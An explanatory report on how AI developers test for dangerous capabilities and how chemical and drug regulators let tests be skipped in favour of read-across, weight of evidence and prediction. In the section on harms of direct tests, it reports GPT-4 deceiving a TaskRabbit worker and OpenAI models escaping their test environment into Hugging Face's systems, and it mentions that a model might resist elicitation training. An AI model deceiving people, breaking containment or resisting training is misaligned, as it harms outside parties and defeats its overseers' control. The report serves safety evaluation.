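# Replacing direct tests of dangerous AI capabilities with extrapolation from partial evidence

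## What is a dangerous-capability test, and why might one not be run?

A dangerous-capability test is an experiment that measures whether an AI system can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a pathogen or breaking into a computer network. AI companies run these tests on their most advanced models before release, and government institutes and independent research groups also run some. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model, who may use it and how closely to guard it. For some capabilities a full test would itself be hazardous, and for others it would take more money or time than anyone wants to spend. Decision-makers then rely on other evidence. Chemical regulators have faced a similar problem for much longer, because they must sometimes judge a substance without the toxicity test their rules normally require.

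### What developers test for

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine capabilities worth testing for, including cyber attack, help with acquiring weapons, persuasion, deception and self-proliferation, in which a model breaks out of its local environment, earns money and buys computing power to run more AI systems. Company policies are narrower. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyber attack, and the ability of a model to speed up AI research. OpenAI lists self-replication and nuclear weapons as areas that need more research, and believes nobody can fully study the latter outside a classified setting. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda from a conference of more than 100 participants, names much the same areas and adds psychological manipulation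 and autonomy.

According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from a Washington think tank, the danger of an AI capability depends not only on the model's skill but also on who is using it and what still holds them back. Explaining uranium enrichment to someone who has no centrifuges hardly brings that person closer to a bomb, but the same explanation may matter a good deal to a state with a civilian nuclear industry. For this reason, some tests measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the AI system than with the other means they already have, such as web search.

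A capability threshold is a level of capability, set in advance by a developer or regulator, that triggers stronger safeguards. OpenAI sets two in each area, High and Critical. A model reaches High when it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical when it opens a route with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. In biology, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training make a known biological threat. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or can run the whole production process through connected equipment with no human involved.

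OpenAI requires protections against misuse before it releases a model rated High, and security controls while it develops one. At the Critical level, it commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework, so the wording may soon change.

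### From a threat scenario to a decision

Getting from a threshold stated in words to a test score takes several steps of judgement. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes the early ones. A developer names an outcome that it must prevent, works out how a person or an AI system could cause it, and designs a task to measure whether the model is capable enough to do so. The developer then runs the task, compares the score with a level fixed beforehand, and decides what to do.

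In an example from Clymer and colleagues, terrorists ask a chatbot for a detailed recipe for a biological weapon, and the matching task is a set of questions on bioweapon development with a cutoff of 50 per cent correct. OpenAI's tests in 2025 were broader. Experts wrote material on five stages of bioweapon development (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release), including how to troubleshoot laboratory work, and OpenAI also tested whether a model could use tools, for instance to order ingredients online. For its automated tests, OpenAI sets in advance a score that it treats as a sign that the model may have reached the threshold. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for slower, deeper study. The company's leadership makes the final decision on the group's recommendations.

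In the cyber version, an attacker gives a model only a goal. At OpenAI's Critical level, the model could then attack well-defended targets by itself with new methods, or find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in many hardened real-world systems. An easier task on the way to that level, again from Clymer and colleagues, is to spot weaknesses in how a system checks its users' identity, given a list of the relevant information. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI first reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in a model called Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, after more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold, the first it had placed at that level.

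### Direct tests and proxy tasks

Answering questions about a pathogen is very different from making one. In a direct test, the AI system attempts the dangerous task itself from start to finish, alone or with a person. A proxy task is a harmless or less harmful task that testers use instead.

For biological weapons, testers have only proxies. Clymer and colleagues write that it would be dangerous to test directly whether an AI system can develop such a weapon. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a statement of Google DeepMind's methods, also concludes that a proxy is needed, because testers can't observe whether an amateur builds a bioweapon with AI. They can, however, measure whether a model helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice exam on how to synthesise a pathogen. The paper also describes proxies that are closer to the real task: open-ended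 questions marked by hand, agents (models with tools, acting in many steps) that attempt activities an attacker would need, and trials in which people try a difficult task with the model's help.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns that accuracy on written or computer-based tasks may not predict performance through a whole laboratory procedure. Results on these tasks are partial evidence, meaning any evidence about a dangerous capability short of a direct test of the model in question. Extrapolation means using the results of other tests to infer the result of one that nobody ran.

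### What a success and a failure show

A single clean run in which a model completes a dangerous task shows that it can do that task. A failure is much harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or it may have held back. The testers may also have prompted the model poorly, given it the wrong tools or stopped too soon.

Such misses have happened. Shevlane and colleagues recall that GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, had existed for many months before researchers showed that it did significantly better when prompted to reason step by step. Shah and colleagues cite a team that raised scores on a cyber benchmark by up to twenty times, largely by letting the model use tools and reason at length. The earlier scores had made the model look much weaker than it was.

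It is therefore important to use elicitation, the effort to make a model show the most it can do through prompting, tools or further training. OpenAI tests at the most capable settings, with the best supporting software available, and on a version of the model that rarely refuses for safety reasons. It still treats any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model may do in the world. Clymer and colleagues would also fine-tune the model, or train it further, on demonstrations of people doing the proxy task. A model that still fails after such training probably cannot do the task, at least by the methods demonstrated. But it might know another method, the demonstrations might be too few or too similar, the training might go wrong, or a sufficiently advanced model might resist it. Shah and colleagues consider it an open question how much elicitation is enough, since there is always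 another way to improve a score.

One way to allow for better prompting is to ask for a margin of safety. If a model also fails much easier versions of the task, small gains from better prompting are unlikely to let it pass the full version. This works well for weak models but gives little reassurance about models near a threshold. Song and colleagues judged in 2025 that tests in general were not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

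Success on a proxy task may prove little. Clymer and colleagues want a proxy to be a precondition of the dangerous task, so that a model that cannot do the proxy cannot do the real task either. A true failure on such a proxy is strong evidence against the capability, but a success only removes one reason for thinking the model harmless. For example, a model may know every answer about a pathogen and still be unable to guide a novice through growing it. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, acknowledges that some of OpenAI's tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has.

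An easy proxy test is useful only until models start to pass it. After that, it cannot show whether a model has the dangerous capability. In such cases, OpenAI has treated models as over the threshold without direct evidence that they were.

### Four ways in which a direct test can do harm

Testing for a dangerous capability directly may itself create the hazard. If the question is whether a novice with an AI system can make a dangerous pathogen, a positive result leaves a novice holding one. The test is harmless only if the answer is no, and testers do not know the answer when they begin. This is the most obvious objection to a direct test of bioweapon capability, and it applies even if the model behaves perfectly and stays contained. Testers can avoid the hazard by substituting a harmless organism, but the test is then a proxy.

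Tests can also produce dangerous information. Shevlane and colleagues worry that the results could reveal a new means of attack and draw money into weapons programmes, that other people could train their own models on the questions, and that a bad actor could reuse the elicitation techniques on a similar model. Testers can keep all of this secret, but that makes it harder for outsiders to check the work. Proxy tasks have the same problem, because a good exam on bioweapon development is itself worth stealing. One design principle of *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biological tasks for AI agents, is therefore that such tests should measure dangerous skills while keeping hazardous information to a minimum.

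Testers sometimes have to make a model more dangerous to test it. If a model refuses every question on pathogens, testers can't learn what it knows, so they remove the refusals or train it on the task. Shevlane and colleagues distinguish between applying a well-known method and doing original research to give a model a dangerous ability. They compare the latter to gain-of-function work in virology, in which scientists deliberately give a virus new properties. This risk conflicts with the earlier argument for thorough elicitation. When testers push a model harder, a failure is stronger evidence that it lacks the ability, but a success leaves them with a more dangerous model on their servers.

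Finally, the model's actions may affect people or systems outside the test environment. During tests of GPT-4, a research group had the model write deceptive messages to a person outside the test, a worker on the odd-jobs marketplace TaskRabbit. Shevlane and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that a badly run test of self-proliferation could lead to actual proliferation. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cyber test escaped their isolated environment and entered the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists the incident among the signs of growing risk. The hazard is greatest in tests of cyber attack and autonomy, because the model can do damage without a laboratory or a person to act for it. Tighter isolation reduces the hazard but also makes the test less realistic. CSIS notes that a safe test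 cannot perfectly reproduce a classified network or an advanced laboratory.

### Too dangerous, or too costly?

Developers also skip tests because they are expensive or slow. Shah and colleagues write that end-to-end tests may be impossible for "ethical reasons or reasons of cost", but these two kinds of reason should be treated differently.

A dangerous-capability test may not be run because it requires laboratories and experts' time, or because it would take too long to fit the release schedule. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was releasing models more often and therefore needed automated tests that could keep up, with occasional deeper studies, such as laboratory studies by third parties, to validate them. Developers also can't test a model constantly during training. Shah and colleagues describe how developers therefore set a warning point some months, or some amount of training computation,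 before the capability threshold, so that they have time to prepare safeguards before the model reaches it.

In these cases, somebody can still run the full test occasionally to check whether the substitute gave the right answer. Nobody can make that check when the full test is too dangerous to run at all, so its substitutes may agree with one another for years without anyone learning whether they were right. A company can also save a month by skipping a test, which gives outsiders good reason to ask which obstacle really prevented it.

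Whether a test is too dangerous to run can depend largely on engineering and money. A cyber test that is too dangerous on a poorly isolated network may be acceptable on a well-isolated one. But no comparable spending would make it acceptable to test whether untrained volunteers can produce a lethal pathogen.

### What can stand in for a direct test

A developer can reuse a similar model's test results, which the EU's Code of Practice for AI developers allows under certain conditions. It can forecast the capability from general benchmarks (standard tests of skills such as coding or science) or from the trend across earlier models. It can set proxy tasks that are harmless enough to run in full. It can measure uplift by comparing people who attempt a safe version of the task with the model's help to people who attempt it without. It can also let the model try something close to the real task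 in a closed setting, such as a simulated network, built so that nothing harmful gets out.

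## On what grounds do toxicology regulators let a test be skipped?

Under REACH, the European Union's main law on industrial chemicals, companies that make or import at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and supply data on its safety. The law requires more data at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Annexes VII to X set out the standard tests, which at the higher tonnages include dosing rodents for 90 days and checking for effects on fertility and on unborn young.

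The company, called the registrant, can leave out one of these tests in two ways. Column 2 of the tables in Annexes VII to X lists exemptions specific to each test. Annex XI, *General rules for adaptation of the standard testing regime* (2006), adds three broader grounds: testing is not scientifically necessary, it is not technically possible, or exposure of people or the environment to the substance is too low to require it. The registrant does not normally ask permission first. It puts its justification in the registration file, or dossier, and ECHA may check it later.

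### Exemptions for particular tests

Some of the exemptions in column 2 prevent duplication. Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2021/979* (2021), which revised the annexes with effect from January 2022, a registrant need not run a 28-day toxicity study if it already has a reliable 90-day one. A 28-day study can also replace a 90-day one if it has shown severe toxicity. The registrant may then take the highest dose that did no harm over 28 days and apply an uncertainty factor to estimate the harmless dose over 90 days.

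Column 2 also exempts substances whose danger is already clear. A registrant may skip the reproductive tests for a substance that causes heritable mutations, provided appropriate risk management is in place. The missing results would probably change little, since the registrant must handle the substance as dangerous anyway. The same exemption is much harder to get for a substance that seems harmless. The registrant needs a comprehensive set of tests that show no sign of toxicity and proof that the body does not absorb the substance, and there must be no significant human exposure.

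A registrant may leave out the skin irritation test for a strong acid or alkali that is evidently corrosive, because the result is already known and the test would only burn an animal. The same applies to a substance that catches fire spontaneously in air or on contact with water, because the test would be dangerous to carry out.

In 2021 the Commission also narrowed an exemption from studying whether a substance builds up in aquatic species. The exemption relied on a measure of how readily the substance dissolves in octanol, an oily liquid, compared with water. A low value suggests that the substance will not build up in living things, but that value alone no longer justifies skipping the study unless attraction to fat is the only thing that drives build-up. It isn't enough for detergent-like substances, for example, or for those that carry an electric charge in ordinary river water, because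 these can accumulate in other ways.

### When other evidence can answer the question

The first general ground, that testing is not scientifically necessary, covers most of the substitutes toxicologists use. HSE's *General rules for adaptation given in UK REACH Annex 11*, the British regulator's guidance on a closely related version of the law, gives three conditions for all of them. The substitute must be adequate for classifying the substance and assessing its risks, it must cover the key measurements of the standard test, and the registrant must document it properly.

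The simplest substitute is existing data. An old animal study may be accepted even if it did not follow today's methods, provided it measured the important effects and lasted at least about as long as the standard test. Registrants must also consider records of harm to people, such as studies of exposed workers. Annex XI lists criteria for judging these records, including a proper control group, a good measure of exposure, long enough follow-up and attention to bias. The European Commission ruled in 2021 that data generated from 1 June 2008 onwards do not count as existing data. Without such a cut-off, a registrant could run a cheaper, non-standard study today and submit it under the looser rules meant for old studies.

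Several weak sources may also be enough together, an approach toxicologists call weight of evidence. For instance, several studies may all fall short of international standards but point to the same answer. Since 2021, registrants have had to explain why such sources jointly support a conclusion, taking into account what the standard study would have shown. If the case is good enough, the registrant must not run further tests on vertebrate animals for that property.

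Structure-activity models are computer models that predict a substance's properties from its chemical structure. A registrant may use one in place of a test if it has established the model's scientific validity, if the result is adequate and well documented, and if the substance lies within the model's applicability domain, the range of chemicals for which its predictions hold. HSE accepts that these models reliably predict some simple properties, but considers them generally unsuitable as the only evidence on toxicity. They do better when combined with other evidence, as in an international guideline on skin allergy that uses computer predictions with chemical and cell-based tests and can replace the animal test.

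In cell-based (in vitro) tests, the result itself affects what a registrant may do with it. If a method has met the criteria for entering formal validation but has not completed it, a positive result can count as evidence of a hazard. After a negative result, the registrant must normally still run the standard test. Cells in a dish may miss a harmful effect, for instance because they do not break a chemical down as a whole body does. Once a validation study has shown that the method works, Annex XI lets the registrant skip the confirmation. Eye irritation shows how far this can go: registrants now test on live animals only if the cell-based tests do not suit the substance or give inadequate results. (With some proxy tasks for AI models, by contrast, a failure is the more informative result.)

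### How read-across works

In read-across, toxicologists predict a property of an untested substance, the target, from tests on similar substances, the sources. *Guidance on the use of read-across for chemical safety assessment* (Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, 2025) sets out the procedure for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and describes read-across as the most common alternative to animal testing.

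The assessor first identifies the missing test result and decides how much uncertainty the decision can tolerate. The assessor then profiles the target substance, covering its structure, its physical properties, how the body absorbs it and breaks it down, and how it might do harm. From this profile the assessor forms a hypothesis about why certain other substances should behave in the same way, and looks for ones with good test data. If a candidate differs from the target in an important way, the assessor can choose another, gather more data or revise the hypothesis. After these checks, the assessor fills the gap, either by using the result from one or a few close relatives or by following a trend across a larger group. Finally, the assessor judges whether the remaining uncertainty is acceptable. If it is too great, data on the target itself are needed.

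The hardest part is showing that two substances are similar in the way that matters. Annex XI accepts three bases for similarity: a shared functional group (a cluster of atoms that gives molecules similar chemical behaviour), shared precursors or breakdown products, or a regular change in potency from one member of a group to the next. Software can calculate an overall similarity score, but Cronin and Schultz (2026) give such scores little weight in *A scheme for the assessment and definition of tolerable uncertainty in read-across*. Different methods produce different scores, and all of them can miss an activity cliff, where a small change in structure causes a large change in effect.

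In one of their worked examples, they wanted to know whether an aldehyde called 2-benzylidene-3,7-dimethyloct-6-enal causes skin allergy. They found no REACH dossier for it and no test for that effect. This kind of allergy starts when a molecule binds to proteins in the skin. The aldehyde can do so by Michael addition, a reaction in which the protein attaches at a carbon–carbon double bond next to the aldehyde group.

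Cronin and Schultz therefore looked for aldehydes with the same reactive part and a similar size, meaning 15 to 20 carbon atoms, since the target has 17. They found two with animal data, 2-benzylideneoctanal and 3,3-diphenylprop-2-enal. The data came from the local lymph node assay, which measures how strong a dose must be to triple cell growth in an animal's lymph nodes.

They then rated each pairing on seven sources of uncertainty: the similarity score, the chemical class, the mechanism of harm, uptake by the body, shared breakdown products, physical properties and the quality of the test data. For skin allergy, the mechanism and data quality matter most, skin penetration matters somewhat, and chemical class matters little. For the prediction to be cautious, the source should react with proteins in the same way as the target and at least as readily, and should penetrate skin at least as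 well. 2-Benzylideneoctanal had the lower overall uncertainty, so they used its test result to fill the gap. Smaller aldehydes (9 to 13 carbon atoms) with the same reactive part were less similar but gave supporting evidence.

Other aldehydes have much the same carbon skeleton but lack the double bond in the crucial position. Some of these do not cause skin allergy, and others cause it through a different reaction. An assessor who chose one of them because it generally resembled the target might have predicted no hazard. Knowing how the harm comes about protects the assessor from that mistake.

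The choice of source substance also depends on the property being predicted. For toxicity from repeated doses over 90 days, Cronin and Schultz put most weight on how the body takes up and clears the substance, and little on the mechanism of harm unless there is a specific one. A source that works well for predicting allergy may therefore be unsuitable for predicting liver damage.

Cronin and Schultz rate overall uncertainty on four levels, matched to EFSA's ranges of subjective probability. Very low uncertainty means a probability of more than 95 per cent, low means 90–95 per cent, moderate means 66–90 per cent and high means less than 66 per cent. Overall uncertainty cannot be lower than that of the most uncertain high-impact factor, so low uncertainty on minor points cannot make up for doubt about the mechanism. They expect regulators to want "very low" uncertainty for required data, and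 occasionally to accept "low" with a reasonable justification.

To find out what experts tolerate in practice, Cronin and Schultz applied the scale to 25 published safety assessments of fragrance ingredients. All but one of the predictions rated low or very low. These ratings show what experts accepted, but the exercise didn't check whether the predictions were right. Cronin and Schultz acknowledge that fragrance chemicals are unusually well studied and similar to one another. Also, nobody publishes the read-across cases that fail. Both men declare that they have served on the fragrance industry's expert safety panel.

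Bennekou and colleagues would hold a read-across to a higher standard when it predicts no hazard than when it predicts one. A false prediction of safety may expose people to something dangerous, while a false prediction of harm only makes regulators too careful. They also warn that regulators may not currently accept read-across in place of data that EU food law specifically requires. Read-across has a larger role where there is no company to ask for a test. For example, EFSA set a tolerable daily intake for chlorate, a food contaminant, from human evidence on the related substance perchlorate, using rat studies to compare their potency.

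### When the test cannot be done

The second general ground applies when a substance's properties make a study technically impossible. Annex XI lists as examples substances that are very volatile, highly reactive or unstable, and those that may cause a fire or explosion when mixed with water. Some studies also need a radioactive label, which chemists cannot always attach to the molecule. HSE extends the ground to very hazardous substances, such as those that would create an explosive atmosphere in the laboratory.

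The registrant must follow the guidance on technical limits in the official test methods. Cost and delay do not count as reasons to skip a test, because the obstacle has to lie in the substance itself. The exemption does not depend on evidence that the substance is safe. If a chemical explodes on contact with water, a registrant may have a good reason to omit a test that requires dissolving it in water, but the result of that test remains unknown. The exemption covers only that test, so the registrant must still run any other required tests that the substance permits.

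### When exposure is low enough

The third ground depends on how much of a substance reaches people or the environment. It applies only to certain tests, mostly those for higher tonnages, and the registrant can qualify in any of three ways. One is to show that the substance stays under strictly controlled conditions throughout its life. Another applies to a substance permanently embedded in a finished article, such as an additive bound into a solid part. The registrant must then show that none of it escapes during the life cycle, that contact is negligible in normal or reasonably foreseeable use, and that workers handle it under strict controls during manufacture and as waste.

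The remaining way is to compare exposure with a safe level. The registrant must show that there is no significant exposure in any stage of manufacture or any identified use, work out a safe level from test data on the substance, and show that exposure always stays well below it. The calculation must allow for the extra uncertainty from omitting the test. The European Commission does not accept a safe level from a 28-day study as a reason to omit the 90-day study, because harm that takes three months to appear could be absent from the shorter study, and the safe level would then be too high.

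Such a waiver is only as reliable as the exposure estimate behind it. Three health and environmental groups, HEAL, EEB and CHEM Trust, object in their *Comments on the proposed amendments for REACH Annex XI* (2025) that dossiers generally contain poor exposure information and fail to cover every use in a substance's life.

The threshold of toxicological concern extends the same idea to substances with little or no toxicity data. Toxicologists sort many tested chemicals into classes by structure and find, for each class, a dose at which nearly all the chemicals did no harm. They divide this dose by a safety factor, usually 100, to get the threshold. If 95 per cent of the tested chemicals in a class were harmless at 0.15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, for example, the threshold would be 1.5 micrograms per kilogram a day. An assessor may conclude that an untested substance in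 the same class does not need a test if people take in less of it than the threshold.

This method assumes that the new substance is not much more potent than nearly everything else in its class. Toxicologists reduce the risk that this is wrong by setting far lower thresholds for substances whose structure suggests they could damage DNA, and by excluding some groups, such as substances that build up strongly in the body. Annex XI does not list the method among its grounds for skipping a test. A REACH registrant who compares exposure with a safe level has to derive that level from tests on the substance itself.

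### Who has to prove what

According to HSE, the registrant must give a valid and well-documented justification for each adaptation, specific to the information that the missing test would have supplied. A company that uses a related chemical to predict both skin allergy and infertility must therefore justify each prediction separately. For read-across in the EU, the dossier must contain a thorough summary of each source study, an explanation of why the prediction should hold, and evidence for that explanation.

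ECHA can then reject the case. Its assessors use a published checklist, the Read-Across Assessment Framework, which divides read-across arguments into six types and lists the points to examine in each. According to *Mechanistic read-across comes of age* (2025), a review of the main guidance, ECHA finds the justification inadequate if the hypothesis is implausible or key evidence is missing, and often asks for more data, including from animals. ECHA accepted only about half of the read-across hypotheses it received with testing proposals up to 2023.

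ECHA may examine adaptations but does not have to examine them all, so a poor argument can stay in a dossier, and the substance on the market, until somebody checks. HEAL, EEB and CHEM Trust complain that many dossiers break the rules, often because of the adaptations in them.

### The attempt to change Annex XI

In April 2025 the Commission discussed amendments to Annex XI with national authorities. One would state that registrants can use adaptations to conclude either that a hazard is present or that it is absent. Another would remove the duty to confirm a negative cell-based result with the standard test. The Commission also proposed to delete the repeated condition that substitute data be adequate for classification or risk assessment, to let ECHA itself request adaptations, and to add sections on further computational methods and on fixed combinations of tests. Some changes would make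 the rules stricter by requiring registrants to justify a claim that a test is technically impossible and to show more clearly why substances in a read-across group are alike.

HEAL, EEB and CHEM Trust supported the stricter rules but opposed using adaptations to conclude that a substance is safe. They argued that having too little data to identify a hazard does not show that there is none, and that two independent sources are not enough to rule one out. They pointed out that cell-based tests can miss short periods in development when an organism is especially vulnerable. They also said that if a negative cell-based result can clear a substance, a positive one should always lead to its classification as hazardous. Current rules allow this for only a few kinds of hazard.

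The groups call this a "paradigm shift", which partly overstates the change. Since 2006, Annex XI has allowed a weight of evidence to show that a substance lacks a dangerous property, and it already exempts some validated cell-based tests from confirmation. The larger change would be to drop both the default requirement for confirmation and the explicit condition that the data be adequate for classification or risk assessment. The groups have a stronger case on that condition, because it requires the substitute data to be good enough for the decision that the original test was meant to inform.

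Animal-welfare campaigners want the rules to move further towards substitutes. Humane World for Animals has urged the Commission to define the criteria that evidence must meet instead of prescribing rigid lists of test methods.

The reform was originally planned as part of a full revision of REACH, but on 27 April 2026 the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not propose one, as reported in the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). The Commission can still amend the annexes through secondary legislation, without the Parliament's involvement. In June it published a roadmap for phasing out animal tests across 15 areas of regulation, which The Brussels Times linked to REACH in *EU unveils roadmap to eliminate animal tests in chemical safety rules* (2026). But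 in late summer it was still unclear which of the planned changes to the annexes would go ahead, according to the National Law Review's *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* (2026). Until the Commission adopts new text, the 2021 version of Annex XI remains in force, including the duty to confirm most negative results from cell-based tests that lack full validation.

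## How well have toxicology's substitutes predicted the tests they replaced?

Toxicologists can check a substitute by comparing its predictions with the results of the test it is meant to replace. This is easiest when the results already exist, but whoever makes the predictions may already know them. A more demanding check is to record the predictions before the results are known. Drug companies and regulators did this for the expensive two-year cancer study in rats.

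### Predicting the results of rat cancer studies

Regulators usually want cancer studies in animals before they license a drug that people will take for six months or more. Since 1997, one of the studies recommended by ICH, an international body in which regulators and drug companies agree on common testing rules, has been a two-year study in rats (guideline S1B). Each rat study needs 500 to 700 animals, according to *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study and weight of evidence assessments* (Vahle, Dybowski and colleagues, 2024), a commentary by industry members of the ICH working group.

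Researchers who looked back at finished two-year cancer studies in rats thought many had been unnecessary. One team checked 182 drugs from 13 companies for three warning signs: suspicious tissue changes in shorter rat studies, hormonal disturbance and genetic damage. When all three were absent, the two-year study found no tumours in 82 per cent of cases. *Prediction of the Carcinogenic Potential of Human Pharmaceuticals* (2016), which covered 289 drugs, reported correct predictions for 92 per cent of those that did not cause tumours in rats and 98 per cent of those that did. According to *3S*, a review of systems toxicology, such analyses suggested that companies could avoid up to 40–50 per cent of rat cancer studies.

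All these researchers worked with known outcomes. In 2013 ICH began a study to test whether the method would work when the outcomes were not yet known. The regulators involved published the results in *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study* (Bourcier, McGovern and colleagues, 2024).

A company taking part wrote an assessment of its drug while the rat study was still planned or under way. The assessment covered what the drug does to its intended target in the body, what other targets it affects, and any signs of tissue change, hormonal disturbance, genetic damage or effects on the immune system. The company then predicted which tumours would appear, placed the drug in one of four risk categories, and said whether the rat study would add anything useful. It could not use interim results, and it had to finish within 18 months of the study's start, or within 14 months from June 2016.

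Regulators from the EU, the United States and Japan reviewed each document separately, without knowing the company or the drug. Canada and Switzerland joined later. When a rat study ended, the regulators judged its outcome without looking at the prediction, then compared the two.

The regulators received 49 documents from 25 companies. They excluded one because it contained interim data and three because the company could not supply the rat study. The table shows the remaining 45. The outcomes are the regulators' own readings, grouped by the category they chose. A drug appears in one of the last two rows if at least one regulator accepted that category.

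| Predicted risk | Drugs, by companies' choice | Drugs, by regulators' choice | Tumours | No tumours | Equivocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer likely in humans; rat study adds nothing | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Uncertain; rat study worth running | 11 | 18 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Tumours likely in rats, by a mechanism irrelevant to humans; rat study adds nothing | 14 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Tumours unlikely in rats or humans; rat study adds nothing | 17 | 12 | 1 | 9 | 2 |

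For 31 drugs, the companies considered the risk to people low enough to skip the rat study. At least one regulator agreed in 24 cases (77 per cent), and all the regulators agreed in 12. Those 12 are 27 per cent of the 45 drugs, and Bourcier and colleagues base their estimate of how many rat studies companies could avoid on that figure.

In the other seven cases, every regulator wanted the study. Their caution led to four studies that found no tumours, but the other three had a positive or equivocal result, so the companies had been too confident about some of their drugs.

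### Where the predictions failed

In the most serious error, the company and all the regulators predicted that a heart drug would cause no tumours, but the rats developed cancer of the uterus at about twice the exposure expected in patients. The same doses had markedly increased the weight of the uterus in the six-month study, but neither the company nor the regulators had recognised this as a sign of cancer risk. If the new approach had been in force, nobody would have run the study that revealed the tumours.

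The prediction was clearly wrong for one of the 12 drugs in the "no tumours" group, or 8 per cent. With so few drugs, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from below 1 per cent to about 38 per cent. The drug it got wrong was also one of only five that all the regulators had put in this group, and companies could most easily have obtained waivers for these five.

Predictions of tumours were less accurate. Only a third of the drugs in the "tumours likely in rats" group clearly caused them, the same share as among the drugs rated uncertain. All the regulators had agreed that seven drugs belonged in the "likely" group, but only one of the seven clearly caused a tumour of a predicted kind. That was a diabetes drug, which caused adrenal tumours but not the kidney and testicular tumours the company had also expected. An insomnia drug was expected to affect the liver and one type of thyroid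 cell. Instead it caused leukaemia and tumours in another type of thyroid cell, at 66 and 72 times the human exposure.

Bourcier and colleagues conclude that positive predictions are less reliable than negative ones, and note that a predicted risk in an organ does not guarantee a tumour there. They are also reassured that the surprises in this group did not change their view of the risk to people, since the tumours appeared only at very high doses or were statistically weak. Their view is reasonable, but the same regulators judged both the predictions and whether the surprises mattered. A rat study also cannot test the claim that a tumour mechanism in rats is irrelevant to humans.

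The sample has other weaknesses. Companies chose which drugs to submit, and ICH had stressed that it particularly wanted cases where they thought the rat study was unnecessary, so the 27 per cent figure may be too high for drugs in general. It could also be too low, because companies had little opportunity to answer regulators' doubts with further experiments, which they could do in a real application. Bourcier and colleagues report that companies wrote 60 per cent of the documents in months 13 to 18 of the rat study. By then staff could in principle have noticed lumps or early deaths among the rats, even without a formal interim analysis.

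### The rule that ICH adopted

ICH's August 2022 addendum to its guideline, S1B(R1), lets companies use a weight-of-evidence assessment in place of the rat study for some drugs. The company considers six kinds of evidence: the biology of the drug's target, its effects on other targets, tissue changes in longer animal studies (chiefly the six-month rat study), hormonal effects, genetic damage and effects on the immune system. If these show that cancer in humans is likely or unlikely, the rat study adds little. If the risk is uncertain, the study is still worth running. A single serious concern that other experiments cannot resolve may be enough to require it.

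Regulators expect more evidence when a drug acts on a new target, because there are no related drugs to compare it with. In the ICH study, they unanimously accepted two such drugs as unlikely to cause tumours. In one case, the company had a completed rat study of a similar drug it had abandoned. In the other, rats had taken the new drug for six months at 54 times the human exposure with no worrying changes. The two-year studies of both new drugs then came out negative.

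The heart drug also changed how regulators read the evidence. Bourcier and colleagues now treat an increase in the weight of reproductive organs as a possible warning sign, even if the tissue looks normal under a microscope. They would have had no reason to add this sign if they had trusted the method and cancelled the rat studies.

Vahle and colleagues write that a company can run the rat study without first consulting regulators. They expected both companies and regulators to be cautious about waivers in the early years.

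### How clear is the answer from the animal test?

A substitute can look inaccurate because the test it replaces is unreliable. Suppose a rat study gives the wrong result at random in one case in ten. A method that always identified the true hazard would then agree with the rat study only 90 per cent of the time.

In eight of the 45 rat studies, the treated rats had more tumours of some kind than the untreated ones, but regulators could not tell whether the drug was responsible. The companies read seven of these studies as negative and one as positive.

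Regulators also disagreed among themselves. *The ICHS1 Regulatory Testing Paradigm of Carcinogenicity in rats* (van der Laan, Bourcier and colleagues, 2019), an interim report, describes a statistically significant increase in thyroid tumours among female rats given an antiviral drug. Some regulators thought this made the study positive. Others called it negative because of other evidence, such as the number of tumours being within the range seen in untreated rats in earlier studies. They generally agreed that the drug was probably not the cause, but differed over whether to make that judgement before or after labelling the study positive.

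ICH compared each prediction with a single rat study, so its figures cannot show how often a second study of the same drug would give the same result. *Prediction of the Carcinogenic Potential of Human Pharmaceuticals* also warns that too many drugs increase tumours in these studies, perhaps only because the rats take high doses for so long. Agreement with the rat study is therefore an imperfect measure of how well a method protects people. The method could also agree with the rat study for the wrong reason, since both rely heavily on rats.

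### ReCAAP and the problem of hindsight

The Rethinking Carcinogenicity Assessment for Agrochemicals Project (ReCAAP), whose members come from industry, regulators, universities and non-governmental organisations, has tried to make a similar case for pesticides. It developed a standard format for arguing that a company can skip the cancer studies in rats and mice, and tried it on pesticides already registered in the United States. In *Assessing human carcinogenicity risk of agrochemicals without the rodent cancer bioassay*, Goetz, Ryan and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that the exercise "lacked authenticity" because the reviewers already knew the results of the cancer studies. Knowing that a test found nothing makes it easier to accept an argument for skipping it.

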